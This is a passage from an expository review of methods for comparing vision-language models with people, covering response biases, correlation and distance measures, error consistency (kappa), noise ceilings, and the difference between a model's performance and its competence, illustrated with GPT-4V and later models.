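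GPT-4V has no bar in the published chart for this question because it always answered 100. The chart shows correlation, which measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together. The formula divides by how much each set varies, so the result is undefined when one set doesn't vary. A reader might mistake the gap for missing data, but GPT-4V's constant answer is one of the clearest differences from people in the study.

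Constant answers were common among the other models too. On the question about the grey block's responsibility, Fuyu and Claude 3 Opus always answered 100, the remaining two models always answered 50, and only GPT-4V's ratings varied.

The wording of the prompt can produce such answers. In a preprint of the study, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues tried four prompts on the astronaut task. Each prompt used either the original description of the scene or a simplified one that explained the picture as a grid of squares, and asked for either a number alone or step-by-step reasoning followed by a number.

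| Scene description | Reply | Correlation with people, costs | Correlation with people, rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | number only | undefined | undefined |
| Simplified | number only | undefined | 0.41 |
| Original | step by step | −0.30 | 0.51 |
| Simplified | step by step | −0.16 | 0.01 |

When GPT-4V could reply only with a number, it answered 7 on a scale from 1 to 10 for most judgements. Step-by-step reasoning made its answers vary, but not always as people's answers did. The prompt that gave the best correlation with people's judgements of rewards gave the worst correlation for costs. With that prompt, the model tended to give high cost ratings to terrains that people rated low.

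A reader could conclude from the 0.51 alone that GPT-4V understood the astronaut's preferences fairly well, or from the 0.01 alone that it did not. The researchers chose their final prompts because they worked best across all the models in early trials, so this choice favours the models, if anything.

These trials also cast some doubt on the constant 100 for the colliding balls. The main experiments limited GPT-4V's replies to a single token, a word or part of a word, so the model could not write out any reasoning before answering. When the researchers removed the quotation marks around the letters A and B, a version they call GPT-4V-Preview changed one of its answers from 100 to 0. The constant answer is therefore good evidence of how GPT-4V responded to that prompt, but weaker evidence that it could not have answered differently.

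### An overused skin diagnosis

Comparing a batch distribution with the correct answers, instead of with people's answers, can also reveal a bias. In October 2023, medical researchers gave GPT-4V 656 photographs of skin conditions and a long list of possible diagnoses, and asked for the three most likely. GPT-4V predicted melanoma in situ, an early form of skin cancer, at a frequency of 37.8%. The true share was 0.91%, or six cases.

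The gap for this one diagnosis means that the total variation distance between GPT-4V's predictions and the true diagnoses is at least 0.37, because the distance can't be smaller than the gap for any single option. GPT-4V's first choice was correct for 6.2% of the photographs, but readers couldn't tell from that figure alone that so many of its errors were diagnoses of cancer.

The same bias can make a score look better. When the researchers sorted the diagnoses into malignant and benign, GPT-4V was right 39.6% of the time and a panel of three dermatologists 68.0%. GPT-4V caught 86% of the malignant cases and the dermatologists 71%, but a tool that diagnosed cancer in every photograph would catch 100%. In a test on chest X-rays, GPT-4V likewise detected 94% of enlarged hearts but also reported an enlarged heart in 85% of the images without one.

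The cause of the melanoma bias is uncertain. The prompt asked for diagnoses "in order of concern", which may have encouraged dangerous ones, and melanoma in situ came first in the list of options. Shuffling the list and asking for diagnoses in order of likelihood would show how much of the bias came from the prompt.

### A close match on social scenes

GPT-4V's successors can give answers much closer to people's when rating what is happening in a scene. In *GPT-4V shows human-like social perceptual capabilities at phenomenological and neural levels*, Santavirta, Wu and colleagues (2025) used 468 film stills and 234 short clips, mostly from Hollywood films. Human participants rated how strongly each scene showed features such as crying, dominance or ignoring someone, with ten ratings per feature for each scene. The model's ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.79 for both stills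 and clips.

Despite the paper's title, these results come from gpt-4.1, released in April 2025. The researchers first collected ratings with older models, including gpt-4-1106-vision-preview for the stills, and later replaced them. An earlier version of the paper, Santavirta et al. (2024), predates gpt-4.1 and also describes the model's social perception as human-like, so the finding is not new to gpt-4.1. However, the figure of 0.79 comes from gpt-4.1, not the GPT-4V of 2023.

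Santavirta and colleagues also calculated correlations for each feature separately and compared the model with single raters and with groups of five.

| Average correlation per feature | Stills | Clips |
|---|---|---|
| Model with the average of ten people | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| One person with the average of the others | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Five people with five others | 0.75 | 0.81 |

The model predicted the average rating better than one person did for 130 of 136 features in stills and 116 in clips. Its correlation was lowest for "ignoring someone" in clips, at 0.27, and highest for "laying down" in stills, at 0.95.

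The comparison with groups of five favours the model, because the model was compared with the average of ten people, while each group was compared with the average of only five, which is noisier. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard correction for this, suggests that a group of five would correlate with a ten-person average at about 0.80 for stills and 0.85 for clips. The model's correlation of 0.74 is still higher than a single rater's, but slightly below that of a group of five.

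These correlations measure how closely the model's ratings match people's average ratings, so a model could match every average perfectly without reproducing the disagreement between two people watching the same scene. The researchers also averaged the model's ratings over five runs, which improved the fit by removing some of the model's variation. They left out 17 stills and 6 clips that the model refused to rate, mostly because of sexual content.

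### Scoring models against the human spread

Several studies from 2026 use the differences between people as their unit of measurement. *The Limits of Learning from Pictures and Text* (Rosenberg, Stadhard and colleagues, 2026) compares how 18 models and 2,043 people described 40 unpublished photographs. The 15 tasks included naming the type of place, describing its likely smells and saying where one could sit. The models included GPT-4 Turbo, and the developer version of GPT-4V belonged to the same family.

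Few of these tasks have a correct answer, so the researchers converted each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The cosine distance between two such lists is small when the descriptions mean similar things. Their human-calibrated distance is

HCD = (d − L) / (U − L)

Here d is the typical distance between the model's and people's descriptions of a photograph. L is the typical distance between one person's description and the centre of the others' descriptions of the same photograph. U is the 95th percentile of the distances between people's descriptions of one photograph and the centres for other photographs. If L is 0.3, U is 0.8 and d is 0.4, the score is (0.4 − 0.3)/(0.8 − 0.3) = 0.2. A score of 0 means that the model's descriptions are as close to people's as people's are to one another, and a score of 1 means that they are as far away as descriptions of a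 different photograph would be.

Models had the most trouble with affordances, the actions that a scene makes possible, such as sitting or walking through it. Their distance was 0.18 higher on these tasks than the average for the other kinds. Rewriting the prompts didn't help. Rosenberg and colleagues found no clear improvement in newer models, although there was a slight trend in that direction.

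They also replaced the photographs with written descriptions of the layout in the sitting and walking tasks. Models got worse, and their average distance rose from 0.16 to 0.22, compared with 0.11 for people who had only the text. Since people could use the text and models could not, poor vision alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

The distance is negative when a model's descriptions cluster more tightly around the human centre than people's do. This happened in 14% of the results for general knowledge, 14% for affordances and 55% for predicting how a scene would change. An average near zero can therefore combine descriptions that are too uniform with others that are too far from the human centre. Rewritten prompts lowered the distance on several kinds of task but also produced more negative values, so part of the apparent improvement came from greater uniformity.

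*Chehre* (2026), a study of how people and models rate videos, measures coverage and variety separately. One measure is the share of human responses that have a similar model response. Another compares how much people differ from one another with how much the model's responses do. A model's responses could vary as much as people's do and still miss most human responses.

Another useful benchmark is a solver with no knowledge. *Evaluation of Multilingual Ability to Use Spatial Deictic Expressions in Vision-Language Models* (Watanabe, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models choose words such as "this" and "that" as people do. The models saw 60 pictures of a disk on a long desk, 25 centimetres, 1.5 metres or 2.75 metres away, and had to name the shape on the disk in a phrase such as "this red circle". The human data came from an earlier experiment with real desks, in which people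 were more likely to use "that" or its equivalent when the disk was farther away.

The table gives each model's average Jensen-Shannon distance from people. The last row is for a solver that uses every available word equally often.

| | Japanese | Korean | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.50 | not calculated |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
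| Qwen3-VL 32B | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Uniform answers | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.42 |

Only two of the 15 model scores are better than uniform answers, one in English and one in Chinese. The uniform baseline also makes the languages easier to compare, since a distance of 0.44 would beat it in Japanese or Korean but not in English, where people's choices are more evenly divided.

Qwen3-VL 8B had the best score, and its answers in English were very close to people's for objects at the two larger distances. But for a disk 25 centimetres away, its answers differed from people's by 0.37, more than the 0.20 for uniform answers. The study used only one prompt per language and counted only the pictures whose shape and colour the model named correctly, sometimes as few as 12 of 60, so the scores may partly reflect the prompt or the selection of pictures.

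Distances can also distinguish between models with the same accuracy. In the study by Riedler and colleagues, three models each agreed with the majority answer on 55.3% of the photographs, but their total variation distances from people's answers were 0.41, 0.41 and 0.48 (Gemma 3 27B).

*Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) tested whether people disagree too much to serve as a standard for all these comparisons. It divided scenes into four groups by how much people agreed on the most critical object. Models did about as well as people only in the group with the least agreement. In the other three, people agreed with one another significantly more than the models agreed with people.

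### When human-like answers matter

A user who only wants correct answers has little reason to want human-like ones, because people misjudge about a third of the block towers and a model that copied them would too. *Testing the Limits of Fine-Tuning for Improving Visual Cognition* (2025), a follow-up to the block-tower study, trained models on towers of two to four blocks. The models then reached accuracies of 0.68 to 0.83 on towers of that size, while people averaged 0.63 over all towers. Models trained on people's answers instead became more human-like. Accuracy and human-likeness call for different training data, so a developer may have to choose between them.

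The distribution of wrong answers can still matter for a tool, but it should be judged by the harm each error does. Missing a melanoma is usually worse than sending someone for an unnecessary biopsy, so a doctor may prefer a tool that errs towards diagnosing cancer, though not one that gives that diagnosis to 38% of patients when fewer than 1% have the disease.

A model used in place of human participants has to reproduce their mistakes as well as their correct answers. A designer who wants to know how many people will misread a chart can't find that out from a model that always reads it correctly. On the four-option question, a model that always gave the most common answer would predict that everyone gets it right, even though 30% of people choose B.

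For some research, matching the average is enough. Santavirta and colleagues wanted ratings of film scenes to help interpret brain scans, and researchers in that field normally use group averages. Volunteers had spent about 1,100 hours rating the stills and clips. A model that predicts the average better than one person does could save much of that work, even if its answers hardly vary. But it would be a poor substitute for human raters in a study of why people disagree about a scene.

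Human-like answers matter most when researchers propose a model as an explanation of human thinking. Such a model should make more errors on the pictures people find hard, and the same kinds of errors people make. A model can be as accurate as people without doing either. Even a close match doesn't show that a model explains human thinking, since a stored list of people's answers would match them perfectly without explaining how people reached them.

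In *CogGym*, Wu and colleagues checked whether Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answers differently from people because it is more accurate. Only 11 of the 258 experiments had published accuracy figures. In those, people averaged 0.79 and the model 0.73, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model's answers were also more human-like in the experiments where it did better relative to people. Eleven experiments are too few to rule out greater accuracy as an explanation elsewhere, but it can't explain differences on questions with no correct answer, such as how much blame someone deserves.

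For such questions, human answers may also be the only standard for recognizing a response bias. If GPT-4V rates every block as equally responsible for a tower's stability, a researcher has no answer key to check the ratings against and can only point out that people's ratings vary from picture to picture in a consistent way.

That standard depends on whose answers the researchers collected. Of the 2,043 people who described photographs for Rosenberg and colleagues, 1,902 lived in the United States. A model could match their answers closely and still predict poorly where people in other countries would sit or feel safe.

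## Whether people and models fail on the same items

A person and a model that each get 80 of 100 items right may miss the same 20 items or 20 different ones. Researchers have to compare their results item by item to find out which.

### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure for this purpose called error consistency. It is an application of Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960 for the agreement between two raters, and its formula is

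κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of items on which both solvers are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their errors are unrelated. For solvers with accuracies p₁ and p₂, c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), where the first term is the expected share of items both get right and the second is the expected share both get wrong.

The correction is necessary because accurate solvers agree on most items regardless of which ones they get wrong. Two solvers with 95% accuracy and unrelated errors agree on 90.5% of items, but their kappa is 0. Kappa is 1 if they fail on exactly the same items, and negative if they agree less often than they would with unrelated errors. It does not depend on which wrong answer each solver gave.

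The results that Mitchell and colleagues got from GPT-4V's two prompts on the 48 minimal ConceptARC items provide an example.

| | Solved without the example | Failed without the example | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved with the example | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| Failed with the example | 5 | 32 | 37 |
| Total | 12 | 36 | 48 |

The outcome was the same for 7 + 32 = 39 items, so c_obs is 0.8125. The expected agreement is (12/48 × 11/48) + (36/48 × 37/48) = 0.635. Kappa is therefore (0.8125 − 0.635)/(1 − 0.635), or about 0.49. The usual large-sample formula gives a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.8, and accounting for the three test grids in each puzzle would probably widen it.

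This kappa compares GPT-4V with itself, so it measures how repeatable the model's successes were, not how closely they matched people's. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) reports the same kind of comparison for six newer models on a path-following test. Over three runs on 300 images, their kappas ranged from 0.64 to 0.96. When two runs of a model both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence of colours 42% to 74% of the time, so most of these failures were probably not random slips.

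GPT-4V's lower kappa of 0.49 doesn't show that the model is less consistent, because its two results came from different prompts and interfaces. The tests also differ in difficulty, which alone can change kappa.

Suppose half the items on a test are easy, so that any solver has a 95% chance of getting each one right, and half are hard, so that the chance is 5%. Two solvers whose errors are otherwise unrelated will agree on 90.5% of the items. Their overall accuracy is 50%, so the expected agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.81. If the chance is instead 50% on every item, their accuracy is still 50% but kappa averages zero. A kappa of 0.5 could therefore be low on one test and high on another. It is safest to compare a kappa with another from the same items, such as the kappa between two people.

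Geirhos and colleagues argue that similar errors are necessary, but not sufficient, for concluding that two solvers use the same strategy. They give the example of two sorting programs that work in different ways but always produce the same output. The claim that similar errors are necessary is weaker when solvers are partly random. Two people who use the same strategy can still get different items wrong, so even a perfect model of human thinking would not reach a kappa of 1.

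### The noise ceiling

A noise ceiling estimates how closely a model could match human data. Even a model that reproduced every item's true success rate would not match the observed rates exactly, because those depend partly on who took part.

Researchers usually estimate the ceiling by splitting the participants into two random halves, calculating each half's accuracy on every item, and correlating the two lists. They repeat this with many random splits and average the results. Each half's accuracies are noisier than the full group's because they come from fewer participants. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this by turning a correlation of r between halves into 2r/(1 + r), so a correlation of 0.60 becomes 0.75.

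The last step is to take the square root of the corrected value, 0.75, which gives 0.87. The corrected value measures how well one group of this size would predict another equally noisy group. A perfect model has no noise of its own, so it can predict a group better than another group can.

Researchers often leave out the square root. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 paper by van Bree and colleagues on this mistake. The corrected split-half correlation is the largest share of variation (R²) that a model can explain, but many papers treat it as the largest possible correlation. This sets the ceiling too low and makes the model look closer to it than it is. In the example above, a model that correlates with people at 0.60 would appear to reach 80% of the ceiling instead of 69%.

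Maier and colleagues also found that common methods can underestimate the ceiling for brain recordings even when researchers apply them correctly. One method underestimates it when the repeated recordings differ systematically, as recordings from different people do.

*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) follows the full procedure for people's ratings of images. The researchers split the participants twenty times into groups of 12 and 13, applied the correction and took the square root. They then lowered the ceiling further because separately trained copies of the same model made different predictions, and this variation also limits how well a model can match people.

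The ceiling can be near 1 even if individuals fail on very different items, because with hundreds of participants the average accuracy on each item is precise. In that case a typical person would also fall well short of the ceiling.

### GPT-4V on six chart tests

*Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* compares GPT-4V with people on accuracy and error patterns. The researchers combined six chart tests into CHART-6, a set of 851 items, and gave each item to eight models ten times, for a total of 8,510 replies per model. They recruited people for ChartQA-Human and took the other human data from earlier studies.

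| Test | Items | Content | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGR | 13 | basic graphs | 1,135 |
| VLAT | 53 | 12 common chart types | the same 1,135 |
| CALVI | 60 | 45 misleading charts and 15 ordinary ones | 497 |
| HOLF | 384 | computer-generated bar charts | 531 |
| HOLF-Multi | 216 | computer-generated bar, line and scatter plots | 1,743 |
| ChartQA-Human | 125 | charts from websites | 50 |

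On the last three tests, an answer within 5% of the correct number counted as right, for people and models alike.

Many of the models' replies were invalid. The researchers used GPT-4 to extract the answer from each reply, and counted the reply as valid only if the answer matched one of the options or contained a single number. The share of valid replies ranged from 32% for LLaVA1.6-Yi-34B, an open model, to 83% for the much smaller MatCha. The researchers therefore scored every test twice, once on valid replies alone and once with invalid replies counted as wrong. The table shows GPT-4V's score minus the human score in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

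| Test | Valid replies only | Invalid replies counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GGR | −56 (−78 to −30) | −58 (−76 to −35) |
| VLAT | −12 (−26 to 1) | −12 (−25 to 1) |
| CALVI | not stated | −37 (−50 to −23) |
| HOLF | −15 (−25 to −14) | −37 (−50 to −23) |
| HOLF-Multi | −7 (−16 to −2) | −14 (−19 to −9) |
| ChartQA-Human | −6 (−14 to 2) | −26 (−34 to −17) |

The second HOLF entry and its interval are identical to those for CALVI, probably because of a copying error in the paper. The true HOLF gap with invalid replies included is therefore uncertain.

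GPT-4V came close to people on VLAT, but the interval runs from 26 points below the human score to 1 point above it, so the true gap could be large. The researchers also chose each model's settings, such as its temperature, by finding which performed best on VLAT. This gave the models a greater advantage on VLAT than on the other five tests.

On ChartQA-Human, the conclusion depends on whether invalid replies count as wrong. GPT-4V trails people by 6 points on valid replies, with an interval that includes zero, and by 26 points when invalid replies count as wrong. If people scored 85%, for example, GPT-4V would score 79% on its valid replies and 59% on all of its replies, which would mean that about a quarter of them were invalid.

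Which figure is right depends on the purpose. Someone who needs a number from a chart gets nothing from an invalid reply, so the 26-point gap describes the model's usefulness under these instructions. A researcher who wants to know whether GPT-4V can read charts may prefer the 6-point gap, since a badly formatted reply could still contain the right reading. But the valid replies may come mostly from easier items, in which case 6 points is too small. The researchers reported both figures, which gives a range for the answer.

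Counting only valid replies instead of all replies can also change how models rank. On CALVI, the small model Pix2Struct did best among the models on valid replies, 23 points below people, but GPT-4V did best when all replies counted.

To compare error patterns, the researchers calculated the share of correct answers for each item, over ten runs for a model and over all participants for people, and then correlated the two lists. Unlike kappa, this correlation is perfect even if a model's accuracy is 20 points below people's on every item, because the order of difficulty is the same.

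| Test | GPT-4V's correlation with people, all replies | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| GGR | 0.21 (0.04 to 0.42) | 1.00 |
| VLAT | 0.38 (0.19 to 0.57) | 1.00 |
| CALVI | 0.31 (0.12 to 0.50) | 0.99 |
| HOLF | 0.44 (0.37 to 0.50) | 0.89 |
| HOLF-Multi | 0.55 (0.43 to 0.65) | 0.99 |
| ChartQA-Human | 0.34 (0.22 to 0.45) | 0.89 |

All six correlations are positive, so GPT-4V tended to do worse on items that people also found harder. Its correlation with people was the highest of the eight models on every test. But every interval ends well below the ceiling. On VLAT, where GPT-4V's accuracy was closest to people's in the all-replies scoring, the correlation was only 0.38.

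Counting only valid replies raised the correlation to 0.63 on HOLF-Multi and 0.43 on ChartQA-Human, both still far below the ceiling. Formatting failures therefore can't explain most of the difference in error patterns.

The ceilings are lowest for the tests with the fewest answers per item. HOLF has about 11 and ChartQA-Human about 10, compared with about 65 for HOLF-Multi. The researchers describe the Spearman–Brown correction but don't mention taking a square root. If they left out the square root, the ceiling for HOLF and ChartQA-Human should be 0.94 instead of 0.89, which would put GPT-4V slightly further from it.

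GPT-4V's accuracy matches people's more closely across groups of items than across single items. When the researchers grouped the items by kind of task, such as reading off a value or comparing several, the correlation was 0.94, though this figure comes from only six groups. A model can score low on the same kinds of question as people do and still fail on different questions within each kind.

### Silhouettes and the models of 2026

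In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (August 2026) applied error consistency to much newer models. They tested 45 models on Gestalt perception, which is how they group and recognize shapes and colours. The models included 23 commercial systems, from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.8, but not GPT-4V. Only one of the four tasks allowed a comparison of errors. That task was to assign each of 80 filled black silhouettes to one of 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and truck.

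The human data came from ten observers in an earlier experiment, who were right 71.9% of the time. Athreya and Malladi calculated kappa between each model's results and the share of observers who got each silhouette right. They compared these values with the average kappa for the 45 pairs of observers, which was 0.489.

Thirty-four models were more accurate than people, but only four of them were as consistent with people as people were with each other. None of the less accurate models reached that level.

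| Solver | Accuracy | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9% | 0.489 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% | 0.536 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.510 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 85.1% | 0.493 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8% | 0.372 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 0.329 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.5% | 0.319 |

High accuracy evidently doesn't guarantee human-like errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more accurate than Claude Opus 4.6 but had a much lower kappa. LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model, was slightly less accurate than people at 70.0%, but its kappa of 0.452 was higher than that of any more accurate open model of its type.

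The 34 models were more accurate than the human observers, but the comparison favours the models. According to Geirhos and colleagues, who used data from the same experiment, the observers saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds. The models had no such limit. With more time, people might have scored higher and made different errors.

The count of four is also uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6 got 18 of the 80 silhouettes wrong, so its kappa depends heavily on which 18 it missed. Eight other models had kappas between 0.45 and 0.489, and some of them could easily have passed the threshold with another 80 silhouettes. Athreya and Malladi excluded invalid replies instead of counting them as wrong, and GPT-5.4 Pro, which barely passed the threshold, had six.

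Ten observers is also a small sample for estimating how consistent people are. Kappas between pairs of observers ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. The published intervals for the models account for uncertainty from the choice of silhouettes but not from the choice of observers.

Each model was compared with the average of ten people, which might be easier to match than a single person, while the 0.489 comes from pairs of individuals. Athreya and Malladi checked this by comparing each person with the average of the other nine. The mean kappa was 0.487, nearly the same as 0.489, and individual values ranged from 0.313 to 0.616. The best models were thus as consistent with the group as some of its own members, but not more consistent than the member who matched it best.

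Human-like errors on silhouettes are also weak evidence that a model will answer like people on other tasks. The four tasks ranked the models quite differently, with rank correlations between 0.15 and 0.62.

### How many trials kappa needs

Error consistency is a noisy measure, and researchers long published it without confidence intervals. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) quantify this noise in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. They calculate bootstrap intervals for existing data by resampling the items, and they simulate two solvers with chosen accuracies and a chosen kappa to plan new experiments.

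In their simulations with a true kappa of 0.5, the 95% interval was about 0.2 wide with 400 trials, and wider for solvers that got nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong. A width of 0.2 is roughly the size of the difference between people and machines in the best-known study of this kind. The width shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so comparing two solvers on 80 items would give an interval about 0.45 wide. Comparing a model with the average of ten people, as in the silhouette study, removes only some of that noise.

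Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per solver, with an accuracy of around 75% and no higher than 90%. That many trials is feasible when people glance at a picture and pick a category, but much harder for puzzles. Volunteers on VisualPuzzles averaged 78 seconds per puzzle, so 1,000 puzzles would take one person almost 22 hours. GGR and VLAT were the only CHART-6 tests on which each person answered every item, and together they have only 66 items. Group averages and split halves are therefore more practical for most visual reasoning tests.

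Klein and colleagues then recalculated two published rankings. The first was model-vs-human, a 2021 comparison of 52 image classifiers with people on distorted photographs, usually with four to six observers per type of distortion. The recalculation supported its main conclusion that people are clearly more consistent with one another than with the models. But every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking.

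The broad order was still fairly stable. Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree, averaged 0.88 between the original ranking and the resampled ones. The paper interprets this as an 88% chance that two models keep their order, but tau is the chance of keeping it minus the chance of reversing it, so the correct figure is 94%. The ranking is reliable enough to show that models near the top are more human-like than those near the bottom, but not to order neighbors such as the tenth and eleventh.

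The second ranking was part of Brain-Score, a public benchmark of how closely models resemble the brain. A model trained with CLIP, a method that matches images to captions, stayed in first place, but any of the top ten could have been second. These intervals are less certain because Brain-Score had not stored the models' individual answers, so Klein and colleagues had to simulate them from the published kappas and assumed accuracies.

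### Kappa still depends on accuracy

Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but accuracy still limits the values it can take. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that it "corrects for accuracy but is not independent from it". For example, a solver that gets every item right has a kappa of 0 with anyone who makes a mistake, so a model can seem less human simply because it has become more accurate.

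Results on the minimal ConceptARC items could not show that GPT-4V makes human-like errors, because a typical person makes almost none. If a person solves 46 of the 48 items, close to the human average, and GPT-4V solves 12, they would agree on 13 items by chance. Even if GPT-4V also fails both items the person missed, they agree on only 14, and kappa is 0.03.

A natural remedy is to measure agreement against the range that the two accuracies allow. Safak (2020), in *Min-Mid-Max Scaling, Limits of Agreement, and Agreement Score*, proposes a score of 1 for the highest possible agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance and −1 for the lowest possible. When agreement is above chance, the formula is

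S = (c_obs − c_exp) / (c_max − c_exp)

For GPT-4V's two prompts, c_max is 47 out of 48, and the score is 0.52 instead of 0.49. The change is small because the two prompts have nearly equal accuracy.

The correction works badly when the accuracies are far apart. In the example with 46 and 12 correct answers, the solvers can agree on only 10, 12 or 14 items, which gives scores of −1, −0.33 and 1. If GPT-4V failed both of the items that the person missed instead of one, the score would go from slight disagreement to perfect agreement. Safak warns that scores are directly comparable only between tables with the same chance agreement and the same possible range. Models of different accuracy don't meet that condition, even though comparing them is the reason for wanting a correction.

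Klein and colleagues offer a different interpretation. Suppose a model copies a person's result, right or wrong, on some share of the items and succeeds or fails independently on the rest. If the two have the same accuracy, kappa equals the share copied. A kappa of 0.49 between GPT-4V's prompts thus corresponds to copying on about half the items. If the accuracies differ, kappa is the copied share multiplied by a factor

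f = 2p₁(1 − p₁) / [p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)]

where p₁ is the person's accuracy and p₂ is the model's. If a person gets 80% right and a model that copies half the results also gets 80%, kappa is 0.5. If the model copies just as much but gets only 50% right overall, f is 0.64 and kappa falls to 0.32.

The two corrections can lead to opposite conclusions. In one experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, each picture combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Kappa averaged 0.331 between people but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. People identified the shape about 78% of the time and ResNet-50 18%, and with accuracies that far apart, the kappa between them could hardly have exceeded 0.12.

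A rough calculation from these averages gives ResNet-50 a consistency with people of about 0.55 on Safak's scale, which would be higher than people's consistency with one another, about 0.44. Under the copying interpretation, ResNet-50 copies about 13% of people's results and people copy about 33% of one another's, so the original conclusion holds. The copying figures are more believable because a classifier that solves few items can come close to its maximum agreement just by solving some of the items that nearly everyone solves.

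However, copying is only a way of describing the numbers, and the copied share depends on which solver is assumed to copy from the other. Klein and colleagues therefore prefer to avoid the problem by choosing items that people get right half the time, which makes the factor f equal to 1 whatever the model's accuracy. In practice, they advise aiming for about 75% human accuracy, which is a compromise because a model that scores 50% would still have its kappa reduced by a quarter.

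Choosing items in this way also changes the test. People judge block towers correctly about two-thirds of the time, which is fairly close to the recommended accuracy. Their accuracy on ConceptARC is not close to it because its makers wanted puzzles that people find easy, and GPT-4V's failures were most striking on those puzzles.

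## What a score says about the ability to reason

GPT-4V solved about a quarter of ConceptARC's minimal items, and people solved 95%. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that neither GPT-4V nor text-only GPT-4 had developed "robust abstraction abilities at humanlike levels". By abstraction they mean working out a general rule from a few examples and applying it to a new case. For GPT-4V, the step from the score to that conclusion needs three premises:

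- The 48 items represent the ability to form abstractions.
- People and GPT-4V had the same task.
- GPT-4V failed because of its reasoning, and not because it misread the pictures or couldn't write out the answer.

If one of these is false, the low score is still correct, but it no longer shows which ability the model lacked.

### Performance and competence

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, approaches this problem with a distinction from linguistics between what a system knows (competence) and what it does when tested (performance). A native English speaker who says "swimmed" by accident still knows the past tense of "swim", whereas an English speaker who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the knowledge to understand it.

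To tell whether someone lacks an ability or something else prevents them from showing it, psychologists remove the possible obstacle and test again. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but when researchers showed them objects, they stared longer at one that seemed to float than at one resting on a surface. They apparently expected objects to fall, and may drop toys only because they have poor control of their hands. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which made it more likely that chimpanzees lack the ability itself.

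Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fair to both. Researchers can give the machine a human limitation, for example by passing its images through a model of the retina. They can give people a machine's limitation, such as a fixed list of answers. When an image classifier labeled certain meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle", people who had to choose from its labels agreed with it more often than chance would predict. Researchers can also give people and machines different material, as psychologists do when they reward rats with water and adults with money.

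Some differences between people and machines remain even in a fair test. Firestone's example comes from the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test, the test of hidden rules on which GPT-4V later did much worse than people. Nine image classifiers scored at or near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best classifier was still no better than chance after a million. Some researchers took this as a basic limit of networks that process an image in a single forward pass, without feedback to earlier stages. But in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) argue from a case study that visual reasoning tasks may not require feedback. So a difference that remains in a fair test may still have a narrower cause than it first seems to.

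Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, object that researchers readily doubt that a language model's high score shows competence but seldom doubt that a low score shows a lack of it. The paper defines competence as the capacity to meet a task's standard under ideal conditions, and calls anything else that lowers the score an auxiliary factor.

It can be hard to agree on which demands of a test are auxiliary, meaning separate from the ability it is supposed to measure. In one dispute, language models solved puzzles about letter sequences but did worse when the alphabet was in a scrambled order. One group of researchers inferred that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Another replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without a computer program. People also have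 to keep track of positions, but they can do so with little effort by looking back at the scrambled alphabet. Whether the models failed at analogy depends on whether counting is part of that ability. Picture puzzles raise the same question about whether seeing the picture accurately is part of the ability to reason.

### Whether the puzzles represent the ability

ConceptARC is a fairly good test of abstraction because its makers varied the puzzles for each concept. Using only the minimal items doesn't weaken the conclusion much, because a solver that can reason abstractly should manage the easiest examples, and the gap between GPT-4V and humans was too large to be due to chance.

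The puzzles are also narrow because they all use coloured grids. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024) reports a different test of abstract relations, on which GPT-4V did much better. Each of the 200 items showed a pair of coloured shapes and two other pairs to choose from. If the original pair had the same shape but different colours, so did the correct choice. GPT-4V chose correctly 91% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

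That task is easier than ConceptARC because the possible relations are always the same and the solver chooses between two options instead of producing its own answer. The two results are compatible if each conclusion is limited to what its test measured. GPT-4V could usually match simple relations between objects, but it seldom discovered an unfamiliar rule and applied it to a grid. Both abilities are forms of abstraction, so it would be too broad to claim that GPT-4V lacked abstraction altogether.

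### Whether the task was the same

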